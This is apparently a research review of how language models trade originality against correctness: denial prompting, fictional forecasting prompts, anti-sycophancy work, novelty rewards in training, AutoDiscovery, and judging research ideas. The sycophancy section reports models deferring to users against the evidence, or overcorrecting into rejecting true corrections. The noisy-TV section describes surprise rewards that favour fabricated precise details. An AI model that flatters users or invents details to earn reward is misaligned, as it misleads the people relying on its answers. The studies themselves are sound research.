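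These documents describe how models are intended to behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the effect of a prompt on correctness has to be tested experimentally.

### Banning the usual methods

One way to force originality is to forbid the obvious approach. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, call this denial prompting. They took 199 of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4 solved a problem, listed the techniques in its own solution, such as for-loops, and then had to solve the problem again without one of them, chosen at random. The researchers repeated this up to five times and used the resulting lists of bans to test several models. GPT-4's own results were:

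| Bans | Correct | Obeys every ban | Correct and obeys | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 100% | 16.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 46.0% | 3.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 26.1% | 0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 0% | 15.3% |

A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests, even if it breaks a ban. With four or five bans, every correct program broke at least one. Novelty is the share of a program's techniques that appear in none of 30 human solutions, a measure Banerjee and colleagues also used.

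The novelty column exaggerates the creative gain. As Hou and colleagues point out, a program that fails will often lack the standard techniques simply because it doesn't work, and nonsense would get a perfect score. Lu and colleagues also report a combined score that counts novelty only in programs that are correct and obey the bans. It rose from 1.0% to 1.4% after one ban, which amounts to less than one extra program on 199 problems, and fell to zero by the fourth.

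Correctness did fall, but banning a technique is different from asking for originality. "Solve this without loops" is a new task, and it may be much harder than the old one or even impossible. The score for human solutions also fell steeply as the bans accumulated. The sets of problems differ too, because GPT-4 ran out of techniques to ban on about half the problems, which left 97 with five bans. The table therefore shows how hard it became to find any valid solution, not how readily GPT-4 would give up a correct solution to be original.

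Lu and colleagues tried four ways to make models reason or search better. Planning and self-correction made GPT-3.5's programs correct more often but no more novel. A tree search made a smaller model's programs more novel but barely raised the combined score.

The GPT-4 version in the table dates from November 2023, and newer models may handle bans better. *CreativeBench* (2026), another test of creativity in programming, found that a reasoning mode clearly helped when constraints defined the search but hardly helped models combine ideas from different fields. Larger models wrote programs that were more often correct but also more standard.

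### Asking for a forecast inside a story

Asking for an answer in the form of fiction allows a model to invent, even if the user wants a real answer. An earlier study had found GPT-4 good at naming Grammy winners when it told a story about a family watching the ceremony, which gave some reason to hope that fictional prompts would help with forecasting. Janna Lu (2025) tested the idea in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, using 12 models and questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

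The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to weigh the factors for and against. The story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question. It insisted that the two never get anything wrong, because some models had otherwise written scenes in which they sighed over a failed prediction. The models saw the same news articles under both prompts. Each answered five times, and Lu scored the median forecast. These are the Brier scores for eight of the models on 334 questions from July to September 2024 and on 130 later ones:

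| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Story, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Story, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
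| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The story worsened the scores of 11 of the 12 models on the larger set and 10 on the smaller one, where both Qwen models improved. The size of this effect is uncertain. o3's score worsened by 0.063 on the larger set but by only 0.017 on the smaller one, and a change of 0.017 is about the standard error of each score.

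Some of the errors were too cautious. Under the story prompt, the two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25 on such events, worse than the 0.16 for a forecast of 80%. At least for those models, the story seems to have made the forecasts follow the evidence less closely, without pushing them towards anything surprising.

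Besides lacking the fictional frame, the direct prompt differed in asking for a range before the final probability, a step Lu had found slightly helpful. Neither prompt asked for originality, so the result is evidence about the effect of permission to invent, not of requests for a new fact or angle.

### Telling a model to be creative

A plain instruction to be creative may do less than people expect. Chat models receive a user's message inside a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found that the template makes replies more alike. When they asked a model for a random piece of news 1,024 times, it produced mostly science stories with the template and a wide mix of topics with the bare instruction.

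Telling a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to be creative, while keeping the template, closed only 9% to 18% of the diversity gap between the template and the bare instruction on three story-writing tasks. It worked better than removing the template for travel recommendations, but it lowered the diversity score for book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

The instruction had more effect on questions than on stories. It closed 50% of the gap on questions from a search engine and 69% on requests for simple explanations. A user would want roughly the reverse, since a story has many good continuations and a search question often has one right answer. But the score measures how far the replies differ in meaning, so it can't show whether the extra variety came from new angles or new mistakes.

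Yun and colleagues measured correctness without the template on a similar Llama model that they had trained themselves. Removing the template lowered its score on school maths from 39% to 24%, but raised its score on a programming test from 16% to 30% and on factual questions from 3% to 9%. The loss on maths seems to come from training the model with the template and then testing it without one. A version trained without a template scored 44% on maths and gave more varied replies than the templated model on eight of nine tasks, though it was worse at programming. For these small models, more variety did not always require less accuracy.

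None of these experiments measures how often a model is right when it is asked for a contrarian or non-obvious answer to a factual question. *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* comes closer, reporting a lower score for QwQ-32B under creative prompts, but there is still little direct evidence on whether such requests make factual answers less accurate.

### Assigned dissent

A user might instead ask a model to play devil's advocate. The role can produce useful arguments, but the fact that the model disagrees carries no information, because it would have disagreed with anything. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. A critic who is free to agree objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so an objection lowers the chance that the answer is right to 40%:

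(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4

A critic who always objects leaves it at 80%, unless the objection itself contains a good argument.

The closest experiments are on debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advocates on opposite sides or a single AI adviser. Debate made them more accurate and better calibrated, even when they began with strong beliefs. One of the advocates must have been arguing for the wrong side, but the judges could also hear the other advocate's reply.

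In *CRAwDAD* (2025), the models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 debated questions about cause and effect, and their disagreement was genuine. When their first answers differed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it changed right answers to wrong ones. Differences in confidence can't explain this, since the models were generally just as confident in their incorrect answers.

A model asked only for the case against an accepted answer might mislead users, because its arguments can look better than its beliefs justify and users see no rebuttal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive on subjective questions when they defended what they already believed. Yet in direct comparisons, judges tended to rate the arguments against a model's beliefs as higher in quality, possibly because they were longer and more elaborate.

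### Correcting sycophancy too far

People often ask a model to disagree more because they are tired of flattery. Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's view more than the evidence warrants. If the user's view is the reference answer, contrarianism is the opposite mistake, and correcting sycophancy can make a model contrarian or stubborn.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. Half of the claims backed a wrong answer on questions the model had got right, and the other half backed the right answer on questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Opus adopted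 fewer suggestions, but it also distinguished less than Sonnet between users and credible sources.

A model that is more confident in its answers is less likely to change them, whoever challenges it, so comparing two models can't show whether reducing deference to users also reduces deference to credible sources. Shapira and colleagues therefore also gave each model prompts that warned it against deferring to the user. Deference to both users and credible sources fell, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. The two drops were closely correlated, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

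Training a model against sycophancy can also make it reject true corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user supply the right answer, adding "I am not sure". In the study, models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections. Some of the refusals may not be overcorrections, because the user gave no evidence and the model couldn't see the answer key. But models trained with the study's own method, which rewards reasoning under uncertainty, accepted 65% to 80% of the true corrections while still resisting false suggestions.

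Counting only how often a model gives in to pushback can be misleading. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a user's pushback makes it abandon 8 right answers but fix 10 wrong ones. It ends with 82 right answers. An instruction that halves both kinds of change makes the model less sycophantic but leaves it with 81. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that sycophancy and self-correction rise and fall together when a model has too little room to finish its reasoning. When it has enough room, they no longer do, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

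The wording of the instruction also matters. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when a prompt leaned one way or the other. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell close to zero when the models were told to work out what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to genuine evidence.

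## Rewards for originality in training

Rewarding originality in training changes how a model behaves in every later conversation, while a request for originality affects only one. Developers have begun to reward novelty in training because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to leave a model with fewer ways of solving a problem.

### How rewarding correct answers narrows a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same problem and compares them:

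advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest become less so.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Five use algebra and are right, two use geometry and are right, and one is a wrong guess. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right attempt has an advantage of about 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The advantages add up to 1.9 for algebra but only 0.76 for geometry, because the model used algebra more often. After many rounds the model may hardly ever try geometry, even though geometry always worked. That won't hurt its results on this problem, but it will on problems that only geometry can solve.

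*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this narrowing in Qwen2.5-7B. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and averaged it over all values of k up to 64 or 256. The last row of the table shows the results with their bonus for rare correct solutions added.

| Training | AIME maths, up to 64 | AIME maths, up to 256 | Olympiad physics, up to 64 | Olympiad physics, up to 256 |
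|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.131 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 0.322 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.228 | 0.304 |
| GRPO with rarity bonus | 0.160 | 0.335 | 0.236 | 0.347 |

On physics, plain GRPO helped when the model had up to 64 attempts but hurt when it had up to 256. On the AIME, a hard school maths competition, it hurt at both limits. Hu and colleagues explain that GRPO can improve the first attempt by concentrating probability on a few methods, but later attempts then mostly repeat the first. On medical cases, however, plain GRPO slightly improved scores at every limit tested.

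*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect narrowing. It treats training as a flow of probability between solution paths and proves that diversity decays when developers reward only a single score, such as correctness. The theorem covers GRPO, STaR (which retrains a model on its own successful reasoning) and direct preference optimization (DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies). Diversity collapses differently in each. Adding a strong enough diversity term to the objective makes training settle on one stable, varied mix of solutions, which the paper presents as a way to keep models both correct and creative.

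### Rewarding entropy

An entropy bonus is the simplest addition. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and training then maximises

average reward + β × H, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each solution path and β sets the size of the bonus. The model that best meets this goal gives each path a probability proportional to e^(reward/β). All correct paths earn the same reward, so they become equally likely, whether they use algebra or geometry.

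However, the bonus is added to the reward for correctness, so the model also earns it by spreading probability over wrong paths. With β = 0.1, each correct path is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one. With two correct paths and a thousand wrong ones, the model is right 98% of the time. With a million wrong ones, it is right only 4% of the time. Halving β would raise that to 99.9%, but nobody knows in advance how many wrong paths a problem has.

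Another problem is that developers usually compute entropy one token at a time. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they write out. Token entropy can treat these solutions as diverse even though they use the same method. Factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 would be a different method.

Hu and colleagues compared their rarity bonus with two other methods that keep a model's word choices from becoming too predictable. DAPO changes both how training samples attempts and how it limits updates, while Forking Token concentrates learning on the tokens where the model is least certain. On maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-8B's average pass@k up to 64 was 0.190 with plain GRPO, 0.201 with DAPO, 0.205 with Forking Token and 0.217 with the rarity bonus. Neither DAPO nor Forking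 Token adds entropy to the reward, so these results are only indirect evidence about an entropy bonus, but they suggest that preserving some randomness in training can improve accuracy over many attempts.

### Rewarding rare solutions that are correct

For the rarity bonus, a larger model from the same family sorts the attempts into groups that share an overall strategy. Training then uses

new advantage = advantage / f^α

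where f is the number of attempts in the group and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. In the earlier example, with α = 1, each algebra attempt's advantage falls from 0.38 to 0.076 and each geometry attempt's to 0.19. Both methods now have the same total, 0.38, so geometry no longer falls behind for being less common.

The formula multiplies the advantage instead of adding to it, so a wrong attempt can't earn credit for being rare. In fact, a wrong attempt with a unique strategy keeps its full penalty, while one that shares its strategy with four others gets only a fifth of it. When all eight attempts are right, every advantage is zero and the formula has no effect, so training rewards unusual methods only on problems the model sometimes gets wrong.

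Hu and colleagues report that the bonus didn't reduce accuracy on a single attempt, and the table shows gains over many attempts. To measure diversity, they counted how many known human methods appeared among the correct solutions in 32 attempts at each of 20 hard AIME problems. The trained model covered more methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, up from two. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the rest of the training.

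### Adding originality to value

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, propose a reward that needs no outside judge. For a request x and an answer y, it is

score = λv × log p(x | y) − λo × log p(y | x)

The first term measures value by how easily a model can predict the request from the answer. The second measures originality by how improbable the answer is, given the request. The weights λv and λo set how much each term counts.

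The score adds originality to value, and value does not measure truth. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a model gives "The capital is Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "The capital is Sydney" 0.05. If the request can be guessed from either answer with probability 0.5, and value and originality each have a weight of 1, Canberra scores −0.59. Sydney scores 2.30, higher than the correct answer, because the model gave it a lower probability.

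The published method averages over tokens and rescales both terms, which would shrink this gap but would not make the score depend on whether an answer is true. Developers can also add a separate reward for the task, such as a point for a correct answer. One version of the method ranks the candidate answers by value and by originality, then adds both ranks to the task reward. If a correct answer added one point, moving up one place in the originality ranking would add just as much. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that training on their score can increase both quality and diversity in poetry and maths problems. The Sydney example is a reason not to use the score on factual questions without a strong check on whether the answer is correct.

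Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, change DPO instead. For each pair of replies, they multiply the training loss by a weight that depends on the reply people preferred:

weight = λd × diversity + λn × novelty + λs × surprise + λq × quality

The training weight adds novelty to quality, but a reply earns nothing for novelty if it lost the comparison of human creativity ratings. That comparison doesn't test whether a reply is true. The training data contained 42,058 pairs drawn from psychological creativity tests. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B produced more novel, diverse and surprising replies than GPT-4o, and quality stayed high. However, the quality score comes from a model that predicts human preferences, so it provides little evidence of factual accuracy.

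### Rewarding diversity only above a quality threshold

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, give no credit for diversity until a story meets a minimum standard:

- If quality is below the threshold, reward = quality.
- Otherwise, reward = quality + diversity.

Quality is the share of three checks that a story passes: it follows the prompt, has a complete plot and contains no comments about itself. Badly malformed text scores −1. Diversity depends on how much a story's genre, style, tone and names differ from those of other stories for the same prompt. If each name in a story also appears in a third of the others, the story scores only (1 − 1/3)⁵, or about 0.13 out of 1, for names.

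Ismayilzada and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. In one, "weighted pairs," their loss includes only the diversity term, which other researchers had proposed earlier.

| Further training | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.378 |
| Fiction only | 0.742 | 0.570 |
| Weighted pairs | 0.534 | 0.638 |
| Threshold reward only | 0.994 | 0.447 |
| Fiction, then threshold reward | 0.990 | 0.705 |

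The threshold avoided the collapse in quality that came with weighted pairs, where fewer than 2% of the stories were complete. But the diversity term may not be the only cause. The model that was only trained on more fiction also completed just 11% of its stories, so imitating human writing probably caused some of the damage.

Without the extra fiction, the reward increased diversity only slightly. Verine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about temperature, that a model has to learn broad coverage before changing the temperature can make its output more diverse. The diversity score favours the threshold method because training optimised that score, but human raters agreed with the ranking. On a five-point scale, they gave the full method 4.0 for quality and 3.9 for diversity, compared with 1.8 and 3.0 for weighted pairs.

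A story had to pass only two of the three checks to meet the threshold, so novelty can still make up for a failed check. A story that fails one check but has perfect diversity earns 1.67, more than the 1.5 for a story that passes all three with a diversity of 0.5. This seems harmless for stories, and the share that followed the prompt fell only from 99.7% to 98.1%. But if one of the checks were factual accuracy, the same rule could reward an answer that is original but false.

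### The noisy TV problem

Rewards for surprise have a well-known failure that predates language models. Researchers sometimes encourage a program to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations it failed to predict. In a maze, this works well at first. A new corridor is surprising, but the program soon learns to predict it, so the reward fades and the program moves on.

If the maze contains a television showing random pictures, the program can never learn to predict the next one, so it may stay in front of the screen indefinitely. With surprise measured as −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to what it sees, a screen that chooses among 100 pictures at random earns it 4.6 per look, no matter how long it has watched, compared with 0.01 for a corridor it predicts with 99% confidence.

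A language model can write noise itself, without having to find a noisy screen. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a surprise of about 10.8 nats, far more than most sensible words. Gibberish is fairly easy to discourage, and both Franceschelli and Musolesi's value term and the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model do so.

A reward for surprise favours precise details. "The treaty was signed on 14 March 1837" is much less probable than "the treaty was signed in the 1830s", whether or not the date is right. Made-up details are the easiest to produce, and they are harder to catch when they are fluent. If the reward measures surprise against a fixed model, the same false date earns the same reward each time the system repeats it.

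### Searching for hypotheses that change a model's mind

Bayesian surprise avoids part of this problem by measuring how much an observation changes a belief. Once a program believes that a screen is random, another random picture doesn't change that belief and earns nothing. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Bayesian surprise = D(belief after the evidence ‖ belief before it)

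*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to guide a search through scientific data. The system changes which hypotheses a language model tests but does not train the model. Given a dataset but no research question, the model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. The system prompts the model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after giving it the results.

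Suppose 2 of the model's 10 replies are "true" before the test and 9 of 10 are "true" after it. The system starts from a uniform prior and pools both sets of replies, so its estimate rises from 3/12, or 25%, to 12/22, or 55%. The system counts crossing 50% as a surprise and then devotes more of its search to related hypotheses.

Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. People with graduate training in science or engineering were also surprised by 67% of these findings, compared with 11% when the reward came from asking the model whether a hypothesis surprised it. In a sample of 175 hypotheses from one dataset, reviewers judged that about 98% of the experiments were valid and about 98% of the code followed the plan.

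Those checks show that the system usually ran a sensible test, but such a test can still give a false alarm. Suppose a test detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports 5% of absent ones. A positive result would then raise a hypothesis's probability of being true from 50% to 94%, but from 5% to only 46%. A search that favours unlikely hypotheses will therefore collect more false alarms even if it runs every test properly. More of AutoDiscovery's surprises went the other way, in that the model had predicted an effect that the data failed to support, and a small dataset can easily produce those too.

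#### How the surprising findings held up

Many of the surprises turned out to be redundant. A follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), showed a model the most relevant earlier findings before asking what it believed about each new hypothesis, and the number of surprises fell by about 37%. Human experts judged that earlier findings already largely implied 30% of the surprising hypotheses they reviewed in neuroscience and 25% in social science. The redundant findings could still be true, but the system was counting much the same discovery more than once.

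Correcting the reward for this barely changed the number of new surprises the search found. That number rose by about 31% only when the researchers also removed duplicates, skipped hypotheses that earlier results had made predictable, and favoured hypotheses least like previous ones.

In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) tested AutoDiscovery against a plain coding agent on 40 tasks. A model judge rated how well the evidence supported each claim on a scale of 1 to 5. AutoDiscovery averaged 3.70 and the plain agent 4.22, although AutoDiscovery's claims scored slightly higher for scientific value. Of AutoDiscovery's 387 claims, 36 did well on both measures, compared with 47 of the plain agent's 381, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival system of their own, and they allowed 40 runs of code per task, far fewer than the 500 hypotheses in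 the original AutoDiscovery study. Still, rewarding surprise gave no clear advantage over asking an agent for well-supported findings.

The most thorough check of a single finding comes from breast cancer research. In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on data from about 1,100 patients. The model's belief in 27 of the first 100 hypotheses rose after testing, but none was clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short notes on them, and the system used the notes to generate 500 more. The model's belief in 13 of these new hypotheses rose by more than 0.2.

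The team followed up the third hypothesis on that list, that two immune checkpoint genes are more active in invasive lobular carcinoma than in the more common ductal type. Doctors had thought that lobular tumours provoke little immune response, and several immunotherapy trials had excluded them. A second group of patients showed the same difference, but it was small. The median activity of one gene was 5.54 in lobular tumours and 5.48 in ductal ones (p = 0.034).

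The team also found more immune cells carrying one of the checkpoint proteins in 12 lobular tumours than in 6 samples of normal breast tissue. This supports the idea that lobular tumours attract immune cells, but it doesn't compare them with ductal tumours. The idea also wasn't entirely new, as earlier studies had pointed to stronger immune responses in lobular cancer.

Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed AutoDiscovery, announced in its newsletter that follow-up research had confirmed the signal, but did not mention the unproductive first run. According to GeekWire, the researchers caution that the findings don't prove immunotherapy would work. Majumder and colleagues didn't have the resources to validate every surprising hypothesis and expect some to be wrong. One partly confirmed finding, chosen because it looked important, can't show what share of the others are true.

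## Research ideas that sound new and research ideas that work

Checking one surprising claim about breast cancer took a second group of patients, a set of tissue samples and hours of an oncologist's time. Most research ideas are never checked that thoroughly. Scientists who ask a model for ideas want new ones, since there is little point in proposing an experiment that someone has already run. But it usually takes months of work to find out whether an idea works. Until then, a human expert or another model scores it from the write-up alone. A write-up can show that an idea is unusual but not whether it would work, so a striking proposal can earn credit for novelty and get the benefit of the doubt on everything else.

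### Scoring ideas on paper

The best-known evidence that models have original research ideas comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each about new ways to prompt language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs. A model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether a person or the system had written each idea.

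The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the experts' ideas averaged 4.84. This difference held up in three separate analyses. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also barely agreed. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, agreement is 72% for finished papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

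The overall scores correlated strongly with the scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but only weakly with those for feasibility (0.10), so reviewers barely penalized ideas that looked hard to carry out.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

The follow-up tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from a topic they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews. These are the average scores before and after the work:

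| Score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 ideas, those final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but not that the experts had better ideas.

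Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the methods would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Afterwards, the reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. Some of the model's plans were unrealistic. Six called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions. Another plan relied on a dataset that, according to the person carrying it out, did not exist.

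The optimizer's curse may also have contributed, because the system picked its best ideas from hundreds of candidates by how good they looked on paper, whereas each expert wrote one. The study wasn't designed to measure how much of the fall this explains.

The scores that ideas received before the experiments poorly predicted their scores afterward. For the model's ideas, the correlation between the two was −0.02 for novelty, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. With 24 ideas, even the correlation for excitement could easily be due to chance. The scores for the experts' ideas were no more predictable, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.21.

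Among the finished projects, though, novelty and effectiveness had a positive correlation of 0.291. If original ideas tended to fail, the correlation should have been negative. It is weak and accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The same reviewers also gave both scores, so a good general impression could have raised both. Some evidence for this is that ideas that lost points for effectiveness after the experiments also tended to lose points for novelty (a correlation of 0.43), even though a disappointing result doesn't make an idea more similar to earlier work.

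### Looking for the ideas in later papers

Spending 100 hours on every idea is expensive. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, tries a cheaper test, which is to have a model propose ideas using only papers from before June 2023 and then look for those ideas in papers from the following 30 months. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas about AI. For half of them it started from an existing paper and retrieved related work, and for the other half it saw only the name of a topic. Software then compared each idea with 27,589 later papers and counted a paper as a match if its meaning was similar enough. Each matching paper is worth

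0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

and the idea gets the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

The retrieval system did much better, with matches for 81% of its ideas compared with 42% for the plain system. A model acting as judge gave the two sets almost the same overall rating (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) and rated the plain system's ideas as more novel. Among the retrieval system's ideas, the judge's novelty rating had a correlation of −0.29 with the later match. One of the plain system's ideas, a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, had no match, but the judge gave it 8 out of 10.

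Jiang concludes from this negative correlation that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. They may well, but the correlation is weak evidence. Most papers resemble the papers that came before them, so an idea far from the earlier literature will usually be far from the later literature too. Even a perfect judge of novelty would therefore probably produce a negative correlation. A brilliant idea that nobody takes up for ten years would score zero. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research trends. For the plain system, the correlation was −0.14 and not statistically significant.

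The metric also measures attention more than truth. The retrieval system's ideas had a median score of 0.403, about what an idea gets for resembling a conference paper with hardly any citations.

Llama's training data also ran until December 2023, six months after the "future" was supposed to begin. The model could therefore have been trained on some of the papers it was meant to anticipate, though Jiang describes the six-month overlap as a safety margin. One of the highlighted successes is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a heavily cited method for controlling image generators that came out in August 2023. The model may have reproduced that idea from its training data.

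Jiang's correlation of −0.291 is, by coincidence, the same size as the positive correlation that Si and colleagues found. The two results don't conflict, because Jiang compares a model's ratings with resemblance to later papers, while Si and colleagues compare experts' ratings with experimental results. Neither shows that novelty makes an idea fail. The stronger finding is that judgements of ideas on paper, by people or by models, are weak predictors of how those ideas turn out.

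### How well models judge novelty

Experts can't review every idea from a system that generates thousands, so developers often use a model to judge them. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested such judges with RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. ICLR's reviewers had scored each paper's novelty. The researchers kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed and converted the scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). For each idea, the judge receives a summary and, on average, 25 related papers.

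The main metric, macro F1, measures how well a judge gives each of the five scores to the ideas that deserve it and not to others. A perfect judge gets 100, and the best of the seven models, GPT-5, got 17.2. None of the models correctly labeled any idea "not novel", although 15 of the 277 test ideas were.

For comparison, picking a score from 1 to 5 at random would give a macro F1 of about 18. Answering 3 every time would give an average error of 0.86 points, less than the best models' average error of 0.93. Yet the models' written reasons covered most of the human reviewers' points, so they could list what was old and new about an idea but could not turn that list into the right score.

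Newer models did no better. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six more, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the best got 17.1. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, so they rated unoriginal ideas too high and the most original ones too low. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the score from a model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. This beat the best rival method by 22.3% on average, but still reached only 20 to 25. They interpret the gain as a sign that the activations contain information about novelty that the models' answers don't reflect. Part of the gain could come from the classifier learning how ICLR reviewers use the scale, although fine-tuning the models, which should also teach them this, helped less.

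#### Small changes to the prompt

RINoBench requires fine distinctions, but *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) sets an easier task, with ideas from opposite extremes. The novel ideas came from top-rated ICLR 2026 papers whose originality reviewers had praised, and the less novel ones came from low-rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. A second version replaced the ideas from low-rated papers with ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one attempt. Some judges did fairly well. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, judging one idea at a time with the standard prompt, had a macro F1 of 80.5 when all the ideas were human and 88.9 when half were generated.

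But the results depended heavily on the wording. In one prompt, the judge read that conference reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and had to identify which was which. Another prompt left out the reviewers, and the judge just had to pick the novel idea. On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by 52.6 points between these prompts, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this result holds even if some labels are wrong.

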